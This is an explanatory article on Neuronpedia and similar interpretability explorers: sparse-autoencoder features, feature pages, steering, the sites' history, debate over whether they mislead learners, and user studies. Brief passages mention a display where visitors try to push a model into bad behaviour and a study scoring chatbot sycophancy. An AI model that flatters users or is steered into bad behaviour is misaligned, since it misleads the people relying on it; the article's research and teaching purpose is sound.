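# Neuronpedia and other browser-based interpretability explorers as teaching tools

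## What an interpretability explorer shows

An interpretability explorer is a free public website where visitors can look inside a language model without writing code. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. On a typical explorer, visitors can look up a pattern that researchers have found inside a model, see which passages of text activate it, and read a short description of the pattern written by another language model. Often they can also strengthen or weaken it and watch the model's answers change. The largest explorer is Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several smaller groups have built others.

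Researchers made most of these sites for their own use. Because the sites are free and run in a browser, they are also among the few places where a student or schoolteacher can explore a model's internals directly. Supporters say that browsing them teaches people how models work, while critics say that the neat labels make messy internals seem too simple. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what the sites display and how it is produced.

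### From tokens to features

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, then gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears in many of these displays because it is small and free, has twelve layers.

For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. An activation is the number that one unit inside the model takes on a given piece of text, and the full list for one token at one layer is an activation vector. A neuron is a single unit of the model's own layers. Most of the neurons people study are in a part of each layer called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

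Reading a model neuron by neuron mostly works poorly because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in the team's own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. A monosemantic unit would respond to only one thing.

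The favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It could do this by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, that is, its own direction in activation space.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can work. A layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, A, B and C. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). When A alone is present, the activation vector is (1, 0). Testing for a concept means multiplying this vector by the concept's direction, number by number, and adding the products. A scores 1, while B and C each score −0.5. Discarding the negative scores leaves only A, so two neurons have held three concepts. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first is nonzero for all three concepts and the second is positive for B and negative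 for C.

In this arrangement, when A and B occur together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and each scores only 0.5, half of what it should. Superposition therefore works best when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Bricken and colleagues recall that in their earlier work on toy networks, superposition arose during training when the useful concepts were sparse.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a calculation. Imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one of them, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two of them, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic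 neuron gives the lower loss, even though a single neuron has no room for superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually look for the directions that represent concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network they train after the language model is finished. The SAE learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features at a time. A feature is a direction in those activations that the SAE has found and that researchers treat as one candidate concept. Some papers, and a few of Neuronpedia's own pages, also call features "latents".

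Write x for the activation vector of one token at one layer. The SAE then does two things:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, turns x into a much longer list f with one number per feature. Each row of the matrix W_enc is a template for one feature, and multiplying the row by x measures how well x matches it. The bias b_enc shifts each result up or down, and a negative bias acts as a threshold by pushing weak matches below zero. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A feature whose number is above zero is active, or "fires", on that token.

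The decoder, in the lower line, approximately reconstructs x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's number in f, then sums the results and b_dec, a baseline that is the same for all text, to get the reconstructed activation x′. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the same two equations for the residual stream at layer 19. Bricken and colleagues use a slight variation, subtracting the baseline from x before encoding.

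Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make one quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The squared term is the rebuilding error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all m feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. If λ is zero, the SAE can spread every activation over hundreds of features. Raising λ makes it use fewer features, but if λ is very high, the SAE keeps almost all of them switched off and rebuilds the activation badly.

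In the example with two neurons, the vector (1, 0) equals one unit of A. It also equals 1.5 units of A plus half a unit each of B and C, because the extra half unit of A cancels B and C. Both combinations rebuild the vector perfectly, but the feature activations add up to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. Researchers also fix the length of each direction (Bricken and colleagues set it to one). Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

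Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. They found that more training data made features look sharper, though they call this judgement subjective, and they never found a single satisfactory metric for whether an SAE was working. They also had to reset some features that stopped firing during training. Later SAEs keep the same basic structure but use different methods to set small activations to zero. JumpReLU SAEs, which are common on Neuronpedia, use a learned threshold for each feature, and top-k SAEs keep only the k largest activations.

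An SAE is trained to reconstruct a language model's activations using few features at a time. Its loss doesn't refer to meaning or depend on what the model goes on to do with an activation, and nobody gives it a list of concepts. A person or another model decides afterwards what concept each feature seems to represent. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic about whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

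### One feature page, panel by panel

A feature page shows one feature's label, examples and statistics. Feature 11,598 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, for example, is about cats. Neuronpedia lists it under the code 6-RES-JB, which the site's documentation page *Sparse Autoencoder* helps decode. The 6 is the layer, RES means the residual stream, and JB is Joseph Bloom, the researcher who trained the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bloom trained one SAE for each of the model's twelve layers. The one for layer 6 has 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers, or 32 features per number.

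The label, at the top left, is a short description of the feature. For the cat feature, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "images or mentions of cats, especially kittens", and GPT-4o mini later wrote "references to cats and kittens". GPT-2 Small takes only text, so "images" in the older label cannot be right. No person checked either label before it went up. Visitors can vote on a label or add one by hand, and a language model scores some labels out of 100.

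Each label appears beside the name of the method that produced it. Both cat labels come from a method that OpenAI devised in 2023 for neurons. According to EleutherAI, an open research group, the method's prompt gives the label-writing model a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by its activation. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a replacement because many features have less to do with the token they fire on than with the token that comes next. Using the old method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled one feature "citation numbers". Every token that followed the feature's strongest activations was the digit 8, and the new method changed the label to "say 8".

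According to *np_max-act-logits*, Neuronpedia's page for the new method, the prompt contains 24 tokens around each strongest activation and the ten next tokens that the feature most promotes. Lin grants that the method may miss patterns that span longer passages, though he had not yet found an example.

Labels for the same feature can also differ, so a visitor who reads only one may miss another interpretation. On Neuronpedia, feature 1,566 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has four labels, each from a different language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's label refers to the Golden Gate landmark in San Francisco, while the labels from GPT-4o mini and two Gemini models describe the word "Golden" in the names of awards, teams or other entities.

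**Top examples.** The top examples appear below the statistics. They are the text passages on which the feature fires most strongly, with colour marking the tokens where it fires. To find them, software runs a fixed sample of text through the model and the SAE, records the feature's activation on every token, and keeps the passages with the highest values. For the cat feature, the sample is 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. This is about 3.1 million tokens, or perhaps two dozen novels. The sample size is a setting, and the Gemma feature's page uses 36,864 passages.

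The SAE behind the Gemma feature has a listed context of 1,024 tokens, but its page uses passages of 128 tokens. If a feature depends on text 500 tokens earlier, these passages are too short to show it.

A logit is the score that a model gives to one possible next token. The **positive and negative logits** panel lists the tokens whose scores the feature raises most and those it lowers most. For the cat feature, the top positive tokens are "kittens" (1.01), "paws" (1.00), "kitten" (0.97) and "pets" (0.96). The token "euth" appears a little lower. It is evidently the start of "euthanise" or "euthanasia", which suggests that much of what the feature covers is pet care and animal shelters. The top negative tokens are "unda" (−0.84) and "Petroleum" (−0.76), with "GOODMAN" and "Sachs" further down. The negative tokens are hard to interpret and probably not worth the effort, because a direction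 that points towards some tokens has to point away from others.

An explorer lists the tokens that a feature most directly promotes or suppresses, and it computes this list from weights alone, without running any text. The software multiplies the feature's column of W_dec by the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation vector into token scores. For a feature in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, this skips the six layers still to come, any of which may change the feature's effect. The list is therefore a rough guide that covers only the feature's direct effect, and the order of the tokens is more informative than their exact scores. It works best for features near the end of the model.

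Feature 2,974 in layer 0 of the same model shows how separate the panels are. Neuronpedia gives it a density of 0.000%, no label and no known activations, but still shows a complete list of promoted tokens, nearly all of them kinds of opening bracket. The list is computed from the feature's weights, so it would appear even if the feature never activated. A very rare feature might not activate in a sample of three million tokens, so the lack of known activations doesn't prove that it never does.

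**Activation density** is the share of tokens in the sample on which the feature fires. For the cat feature it is 0.068%, or roughly 2,100 tokens out of 3.1 million. The top examples show only the few dozen strongest activations, so users don't see most of the tokens on which the feature fires. Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.012% for a feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which would be under 400 tokens in a sample of the same size. GPT-4o mini's label for the Llama feature concerns the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models, while the tokens the feature most promotes are "Explanation" and its variants.

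In the **live test box**, a visitor can type any sentence, and a server runs the model and the SAE on it and returns the feature's activation on each token. Lin and Bloom (2024) explain in *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* that they built it because the strongest examples "can be misleading" and researchers need to test their reading of a feature on new text. This is the most useful panel for learners because everyone sees the same top examples, but here they can try "lion", "catalogue" or a sentence about dogs and see whether the label holds.

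**Steering** means changing a model's output by adding or suppressing a feature while the model runs. In its simplest form, the software adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector at each token, and the later layers then process the result. The visitor sets the strength. In the best-known case, from 2024, Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model's replies began to centre on the bridge. How much this proves about the feature is a separate question.

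A smaller panel lists the features whose directions are closest to this one. On some pages, another panel compares the feature with the individual units of its layer. For one feature in a Gemma model, the best-aligned unit accounts for 0.7% of the feature's weight, so the feature is a combination of many units rather than a single neuron. Visitors can comment on features and collect them in lists, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. They can also embed a page in another website and choose which panels to include, so a teacher could show the examples without the label.

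### How Neuronpedia grew

Neuronpedia was first meant for a more general audience than it serves now. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, dates it to the summer of 2023, when he started building a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He used data and code from OpenAI and from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's site listing the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Neuronpedia soon became a game with pixel art, a leaderboard and a shop. Players read passages that activated a neuron and described what it responded to, and a language model scored their descriptions. Lin designed the game to need no technical knowledge and hoped it would interest the general public in AI safety. Players wrote more than 10,000 descriptions, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

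Lin closed the game in early 2024 because, by his account, it answered one narrow research question and he wanted to serve more researchers. With Bloom setting the direction, he rebuilt Neuronpedia as a platform for people who train SAEs. They upload their work, and the site makes the feature pages. In another posting of the same announcement, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, Lin and Bloom called the automatic labels "not currently amazing". They also wrote that SAEs might turn out to be a poor tool, and that if so, they hoped to help find that out quickly.

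The look of Neuronpedia's pages comes from the feature displays that Anthropic published with its 2023 SAE paper. Callum McDougall wrote a free program that reproduced those displays and presented it in the *sae-vis announcement post*. Neuronpedia used his program and then an extended version of it, which the *SAEDashboard* entry on PyPI, the public index of Python software, credits to Decode Research. So a newcomer to Neuronpedia is looking at a tool that specialists designed for one another.

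On 31 March 2025 Lin released the site's code and data. The data then ran to more than four terabytes and covered 11 models, over 60 million features and similar units, and over 50 million labels. Anyone can now set up a private copy with other models in it. New kinds of display followed:

| Date | Addition |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Attribution graphs, with Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Assistant Axis; Gemma Scope 2, SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models |
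| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders, with Anthropic |
| June 2026 | HeadVis, for attention heads |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens |
| October 2026 | An improved Jacobian lens; a display-design project with the MIT Media Lab |

An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Lin reported in June 2025 that users had already made almost 5,000 by typing a sentence and waiting a few seconds. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced the Assistant Axis, a display that Neuronpedia made with Anthropic to go with a paper by Lu and colleagues. It puts an ordinary Llama 70B beside a version whose activations the software keeps within limits, so visitors can try to push both into bad behaviour and compare the results.

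Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic built a viewer for them, modeled on the feature page (*HeadVis*, 2026). Lin and Chanin then put more than 36,000 heads from 37 models online (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

The newest displays put activations into words. On Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* page (2026), a visitor picks a scenario, such as a model planning a rhyme or keeping a secret word, and a second model writes in English what the activation at a chosen token is supposed to contain. The Jacobian lens lists words instead of sentences. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) show it on a question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, where the top entry is "spiders", a word that is not in the question.

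Neuronpedia's total size is hard to work out. Its home page in October 2026 offers more than five terabytes of data, about forty models and a search over 50 million features, but Gemma Scope 2 alone added more than 64 million features. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models. All the models listed on the home page have public weights, which anyone may download. A visitor who wants to look inside a commercial chatbot will find a smaller, open relative of it, apart from a few ready-made graphs that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

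Lin still runs the site, under the organisation Decode Research, which also makes SAELens, a widely used program for training SAEs. He started with a three-month grant and his own savings. A year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on long-term risks, paid for the site's turn to research in 2024. Its listed supporters now include the same fund, Open Philanthropy (a large foundation), the funding platform Manifund, and Anthropic. Anthropic therefore helps fund the site and also supplies several of its most prominent displays. This is public and doesn't make the displays wrong, but a teacher who presents Neuronpedia as a neutral reference should know it.

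### Other public explorers

The oldest well-known explorer is the OpenAI Microscope of 2020, which covers image-recognition networks. For each neuron, it shows photographs that activate the neuron alongside synthetic images generated to activate it as much as possible. In 2023 OpenAI released a neuron viewer for GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small. Each neuron has a page with top examples and a label written by GPT-4. The viewer has no features because it predates the wide use of SAEs, so users encounter all the difficulties of polysemantic neurons.

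Anthropic publishes feature browsers alongside its papers. The one from October 2023 covers 90 different SAEs on the same tiny model. It also lets a reader start from a text and see which features are active on each token, and it has a map that places similar features close together. The token view and the map show a beginner how many features are active at once and how alike many of them are, which a single feature's page cannot. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) came with a browser of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that people were using at the time. Visitors to either browser can look through the features but cannot type in new text or steer the model.

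Goodfire's 2024 chat preview let visitors adjust features while talking to Llama 3, so they used features mainly as controls and only secondarily as objects of study. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, released an interface the same year that works with neurons instead. It shows which neurons, identified by automatic labels, contributed to a reply, and lets the visitor strengthen or silence whole groups of them, such as those behind an irrelevant association that misled the model. This suits a learner who wants to know where a puzzling answer came from, whereas a visitor to a feature page starts with the feature and has to find a use for it.

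Only one of these sites is written mainly for ordinary readers. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) is an illustrated lesson from Google's PAIR group, which works on how people and AI systems interact. It explains activations, superposition and SAE training in short steps. The reader then clicks on an unlabelled feature, sees the texts that activate it and watches a label emerge, and so learns where labels come from before seeing thousands of them. Next, the lesson maps the 16,384 features in one Gemma SAE. A large share of them concern computer code, which the lesson attributes to the training data. It also embeds a Neuronpedia demonstration of steering. Because the lesson and Neuronpedia rely partly on the same tools and the same kind of automatic label, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

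Neuronpedia is actively maintained, with new tools added every month or two in 2026. The PAIR lesson and Anthropic's 2023 article are also still online. OpenAI's two sites, Goodfire's preview and Transluce's interface have no comparable record of upkeep, so a teacher should check the links before planning a class around them.

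## Two views of what browsing a model teaches

A class built around an explorer makes sense only if looking at a model's features teaches students something true about how models work. The people who build explorers think it does, and some think there is no substitute for it. But several people who have examined features closely worry that the displays make a model's internals look much neater than they are. Most of the arguments come from launch announcements, blog posts and comment threads written for researchers, so they apply to classrooms only indirectly.

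### Learning by direct inspection

Lin's original objectives for Neuronpedia, which he listed in 2023, included public engagement, awareness and education in AI safety. He hoped that millions of people would eventually solve a neuron a day, like a crossword, and thought that thousands of them might go on to work in the field. Players of the site's game did by hand roughly what a model now does when it writes the label for a feature page.

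The aim of reaching everyone continued after the game ended, though with less emphasis on teaching. Lin subtitled his 2025 open-source announcement "Interpretability tools for absolutely everyone, for free", but he said the purpose was to speed up research. Neuronpedia now offers free tools for testing ideas about models with "no setup and no GPU" (the expensive chip that usually runs them). Without an explorer, a student would have to download a model and an SAE and write the code to connect them. When Anthropic released its attribution-graph tools, it hoped to help "the broader community" study the inner workings of language models. That probably meant researchers outside the company more than schoolchildren, though both can open the same page.

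Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024) makes the most direct argument for hands-on use. The company's researchers observed that most interpretability work had reached people only as papers or feature browsers. They believed that people can understand a technology in detail only by using it, because that is how they discover its strengths and weaknesses. This argument favours the live test box and steering controls over browsing top examples alone. Goodfire reported no test of this belief on users, and it retired the demo in February 2026.

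Supporters can point to at least three things a learner might gain. One is seeing that a concept can be a direction in a model's activations, which is hard to convey in words. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B using SAEs available through Neuronpedia. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas and mojitos without steering, and about coffee when the researchers turned up a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". Turning the feature down removed coffee from an answer about Swedish breakfasts. The feature also fired on German and Japanese translations of an English passage about coffee, so it was responding to more than the spelling of one word.

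Learners can also practise testing a hypothesis. Ronge and colleagues use a two-part standard from the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input, and if changing it changes the role the concept plays in the output. On a feature page, learners can check the first condition with the live test box and the second by steering. One feature in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", also fires on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". The researchers then gave the model a sentence about people at a funeral lowering something. Normally the model wrote "coffin", but with the feature suppressed it wrote "casket". A student could repeat both steps in a few minutes and write a better description than the one on the page.

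Finally, learners see features that papers would rarely choose as examples. Ronge and colleagues found one labeled as being about climate change that fires on more than 96% of tokens. Goodfire's team quickly tried many features and found that some were easy to steer with, while others that looked similar had little or no effect. They also found "echo" features, which repeat one another. Turning up one echo was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing it often meant turning down several. They suspected that the model partly repairs itself when a single feature is missing. These findings are useful to beginners, but the people who made them already knew what a normal feature looked like.

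### A picture that is too tidy

The opposing view is that most displays are accurate in what they show, but several reasonable design choices each remove some of the messy detail, and a newcomer cannot tell how much is missing. Different critics have made different parts of this argument.

Browsing starts with the top examples, where a feature's pattern is usually clearest. In 2024 Aaron Scher, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, used Anthropic's browser for Claude 3 Sonnet to look at weaker activations too. He chose a feature for the idea of AI as a threat to humanity and expected the weakest examples to be only slightly related to it, but some were closely related, including a passage about machines programmed to destroy all technology except their own. This showed that how strongly a feature activates can be a poor guide to how much of the concept is present, which he could not have learned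 from the top examples. Scher said he picked this example himself, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Scher was commenting on *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), a post in which the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made a broader version of the complaint. Casper wrote that Anthropic's new paper on Claude 3 Sonnet relied on cherry-picked examples and "streetlight demos", named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He wanted researchers to choose changes to a model in advance and then test whether features could make them. Anthropic had instead shown changes that its features turned out to make well. Anyone who learns about steering from the Golden Gate Bridge feature has the same problem, since Anthropic picked that feature from millions.

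The label then affects how a visitor reads the examples. In 2023, one early player of the Neuronpedia game wondered whether showing other people's answers straight away would cause confirmation bias, and another was already avoiding them until he had formed his own opinion. Lin agreed that there was a risk, but he kept the answers visible because he didn't want players to submit near-duplicates such as "banana" and "bananas".

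A short label also favours a single clean concept, even when the unit has none. Neel Nanda suggested giving players a button for "this seems like a polysemantic mess". The game's scoring had a similar bias. Lin gave the example of a neuron that activates most strongly on passages containing "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best description is "cat" after a colour, but "the word 'cat'" would often score higher. He also thought it was difficult to make a game of this because a neuron, unlike a Wordle puzzle, may not have a right answer.

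Sharing adds another layer of selection. When Lin and Bloom relaunched the site in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, they made nearly everything on it "sharable by default" and invited users to star the features they found interesting. Every feature page has its own link, which helps researchers compare notes. But people presumably tend to share what strikes them, so a student who arrives through a link or somebody's list has probably skipped the dull and confusing pages. The same links make criticism easier, since anyone can look up the coffin feature by its number.

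What the SAE failed to capture has no page at all. Goodfire's researchers write a model's activation as

x = x′ + ε

where x′ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is everything it missed. When they steer, they change the features that make up x′ and add ε back untouched. A feature browser has a page for each feature in x′ and none for ε, so a visitor can't search for what is missing or see how large it is. Ronge and colleagues add that Anthropic's researchers thought even their largest SAE, with about 34 million features, was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. If a student searches for a concept and finds nothing, the model may lack the concept, but it is also possible that the SAE missed it or that the label describes it badly.

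Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described in September 2026 how researchers had themselves gone from excitement to doubt. In 2023 they were excited by clear features, such as one for "God" in a model with only 512 neurons. By 2024 and 2025, closer observation suggested that such a feature might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Teams that mapped the same model produced different maps. If specialists took a year or more to see this, a student is unlikely to see it by looking at one page for five minutes. Alexander is summarising other people's work and calls his essay a personal reference document, so it is better evidence of how researchers' views changed than of how any particular feature behaves. He still considers SAEs good enough for some everyday work.

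Casper thought that tidy demonstrations had already misled people in power. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the British Parliament in a letter that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Nanda and another commenter, Cody Rushing, replied that the firm was to blame for a false claim and that Anthropic had been clear about how much work remained. Casper called their points basically fair but still suspected that headings like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed. Nobody in the discussion suggested that the letter's writers had used a feature browser, so the episode is better evidence about the effect of headings than about the effect of browsing.

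In the same thread, Chris Leong defended showing the best cases, arguing that some eye-catching results are important for building excitement about the research. A teacher could say the same about a first lesson, which needs an example that works. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that overrating is especially bad in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures. His objection has less force in a classroom, as long as the students see some of the failures later.

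### Common ground and points of dispute

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Ronge and colleagues call Neuronpedia an "excellent" resource, and it supplied the SAEs for their experiments. Neither side thinks the sites should close, and both accept that labels are unreliable. Goodfire's team found that its labeling worked poorly on many of the most influential features, which often fire on punctuation or special tokens. Claude, which wrote the labels, would describe the token and overlook what the feature represented about the surrounding text. Lin calls interpretability an unsolved problem and says that anyone who claims otherwise is misinformed or "trying to sell you something". The two sides disagree about what browsing teaches visitors who haven't read these warnings.

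It is unclear whether such visitors learn anything lasting. The clearest accounts of learning from explorers come from people who already understood the technique, such as Scher and the Goodfire team. Players of the Neuronpedia game were less expert. Their success against GPT-4 shows that they could spot patterns in text, but not what they understood about language models a month later. Only studies that test people after they use a display can show what they retain.

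The two views predict opposite effects on users' confidence. Goodfire expected users to run into the technique's weaknesses and adjust their opinion of it. The critics expect users to become too confident in the technique, because a page mostly shows it succeeding. Both could be right about different visitors, since someone who types "coffin" into the test box has a different experience from someone who only reads the label. A fall in confidence isn't always progress either, because a student who concludes from the coffin feature that all features are nonsense is also wrong.

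The evidence conflicts on whether labels fit their features. Goodfire gave a language model one feature's label and four passages, one that activated the feature and three from features with similar labels. It reported that its labels distinguished even similar features. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee-related features from one layer and wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label. They expected each feature to respond most strongly to its own list, but only one of the five did. They also found three features in different layers with the same label, "references to coffee", that fired differently on the same text. The two teams used different SAEs, labels and tests, so both results may be correct. A related question is how well a few dozen top examples represent all the text on which a feature fires.

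Even a label that fits may describe something that isn't a real unit of the model. In 2024 a reader asked Lin and Bloom whether SAEs might reveal patterns in the text rather than in the network. One of them answered that Anthropic had trained an SAE on an untrained model with random weights, and that its features looked noticeably different. Many of the random model's features responded to single words such as "file" or "nature", so a page for a single-word feature is weak evidence of what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report that in many settings SAEs trained on random models get label scores similar to those trained on real ones, so a good score on a feature page doesn't establish that the feature reflects something the model learned.

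*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that changing only the random starting values of training produced different sets of features from the same model. Critics take this to mean that a feature page shows one of many possible ways to divide up a model. Supporters can reply that a division may be useful without being unique, as on a map. In October 2026, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata complicated the dispute by claiming that neurons that had looked messy to observers were in fact orderly.

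The newest displays may not show visitors the model's own computation. According to Neuronpedia, its attribution graphs "show the steps inside a model as it writes", and its natural language autoencoders translate activations into plain English. But researchers compute an attribution graph on a replacement model, an approximate copy built from features, so the graph directly shows the copy's steps, not necessarily the original model's. The autoencoders' interpreter is itself a language model, as Alexander points out, and he says such models tend to make "shameless guesses" when they don't know the answer. Visitors can't tell these guesses from correct readings by the wording alone, because both are in fluent English.

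Supporters' best reply comes from experiments that change the internal activity a display shows and then check the model's answer. Alexander describes one that Anthropic ran with the method behind the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation pushes the model towards saying. When the model was asked about the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, "France" was active internally. When the researchers replaced it with "China", the model answered with the yuan. This is good evidence that the model uses what the lens picks up, although it may also use a great deal that the lens misses.

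## What user studies show about learning and belief

Lin wanted Neuronpedia to educate the public, and Goodfire's researchers believed that people come to understand a technology by using it. A brief search found no study that measured what people learned from Neuronpedia or any other feature explorer. In one of the nearest studies, experts judged how usable a feature explorer was. In others, researchers showed members of the public a display of a chatbot's activations and measured how well they judged the chatbot and how much they trusted it. These studies bear mainly on the critics' prediction that looking inside a model makes people more confident without making them better informed.

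### Experts using a feature explorer

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEfarer, a tool that closely resembles Neuronpedia's feature pages. It runs inside a programming notebook rather than on a public website, but it has the same kind of top examples and a box for trying out new text. The researchers built it for models that sort text into categories, and the model in the study sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The model's SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which fire on any one token. For each feature, SAEfarer also charts how the model sorted the articles on which the feature fires, so users can look for features associated with mistakes.

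The five participants were PhD students researching interpretability or explainability, and all of them already knew about SAEs. Each spent two hours on a video call with the researchers that included a tutorial, practice questions and 30 minutes of free exploration. The practice questions were used only to check that participants could read the charts, and the study did not compare what participants knew before and after. The tool averaged 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good".

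The students soon ran into the tool's limits. A feature's activation on a word depends on the rest of the article, but the examples showed only a few words on either side, so someone who copied those words into the test box could get different activations. Some features made no sense to the participants, and others did not respond to test sentences as expected. One participant called SAEfarer a nice tool but said it "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Most participants also wanted to see every feature that fires on a text, but SAEfarer shows only one at a time.

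This fits Goodfire's expectation that users would discover a technique's weaknesses by using it. But these users could recognise a bad feature. A beginner who copies an example into the test box and gets a different result could easily conclude that they had misunderstood the feature. Kerrigan and colleagues did not test the tool on people new to SAEs, which they list as a limitation.

### Designing a chatbot with its activations on display

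Two experiments at the MIT Media Lab recruited members of the public. For *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) recruited 80 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant designed an emotional support chatbot by writing its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. They then had ten minutes to chat with it and could revise the prompt. Before chatting, 42 participants saw a display of how the prompt affected the model's activations, while the other 38 saw only a list of traits with definitions.

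The display used directions in activation space for eight traits the researchers chose in advance, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them), rather than SAE features. For each trait, they had a small Llama model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to show compassion or to be detached. They then subtracted the average activations in one case from the average in the other. An SAE feature is also a direction, but the researchers set up these contrasts themselves, so they knew from the start what each direction was supposed to mean.

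The score for a new system prompt depends on how far the model's activation points in that direction:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here a is the activation vector at the prompt's last token, v is the trait's direction and ‖v‖ is the length of v. In an invented example, if v is (3, 4) and a is (6, 8), the score is 50 / 25 = 2, because a is twice v. If a is (4, −3), the score is 0. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, using prompts written to push each trait to its extremes. Participants saw the scores on a sunburst, a round chart with a wedge for each end of each trait, where a longer wedge meant a stronger trait. Desirable traits were in a green sector and harmful ones in a red sector.

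All participants predicted their chatbot's traits before anyone saw the display. Their predictions tended to rise and fall with the scores, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, but on average they were too high or too low for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and much less serious.

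The figure of 11 out of 15 sounds worse than it is. The 15 "traits" are the two ends of eight scales, without "toxic", which had no activation to analyse. Four of the 11 also depend on scores that did poorly in testing. The researchers had another language model write system prompts expressing a trait at five strengths, then checked how closely the scores followed. Strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 56% to 57% for encouragement and sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

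Participants also had to guess a position on a scale they had never seen, whose ends the researchers had set using extreme prompts. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting participants' answers to the scale used for the scores may have made their predictions look more extreme than they were. The study is therefore better evidence that people cannot guess these scores than that they misunderstand their chatbots.

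The display then made little difference to what people did:

| Average per participant | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Different system prompts tried | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Got the character they wanted (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (p = .042; a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the display had no effect). The two groups' final chatbots had similar trait scores. People who saw the display felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour than those who did not, but they rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again.

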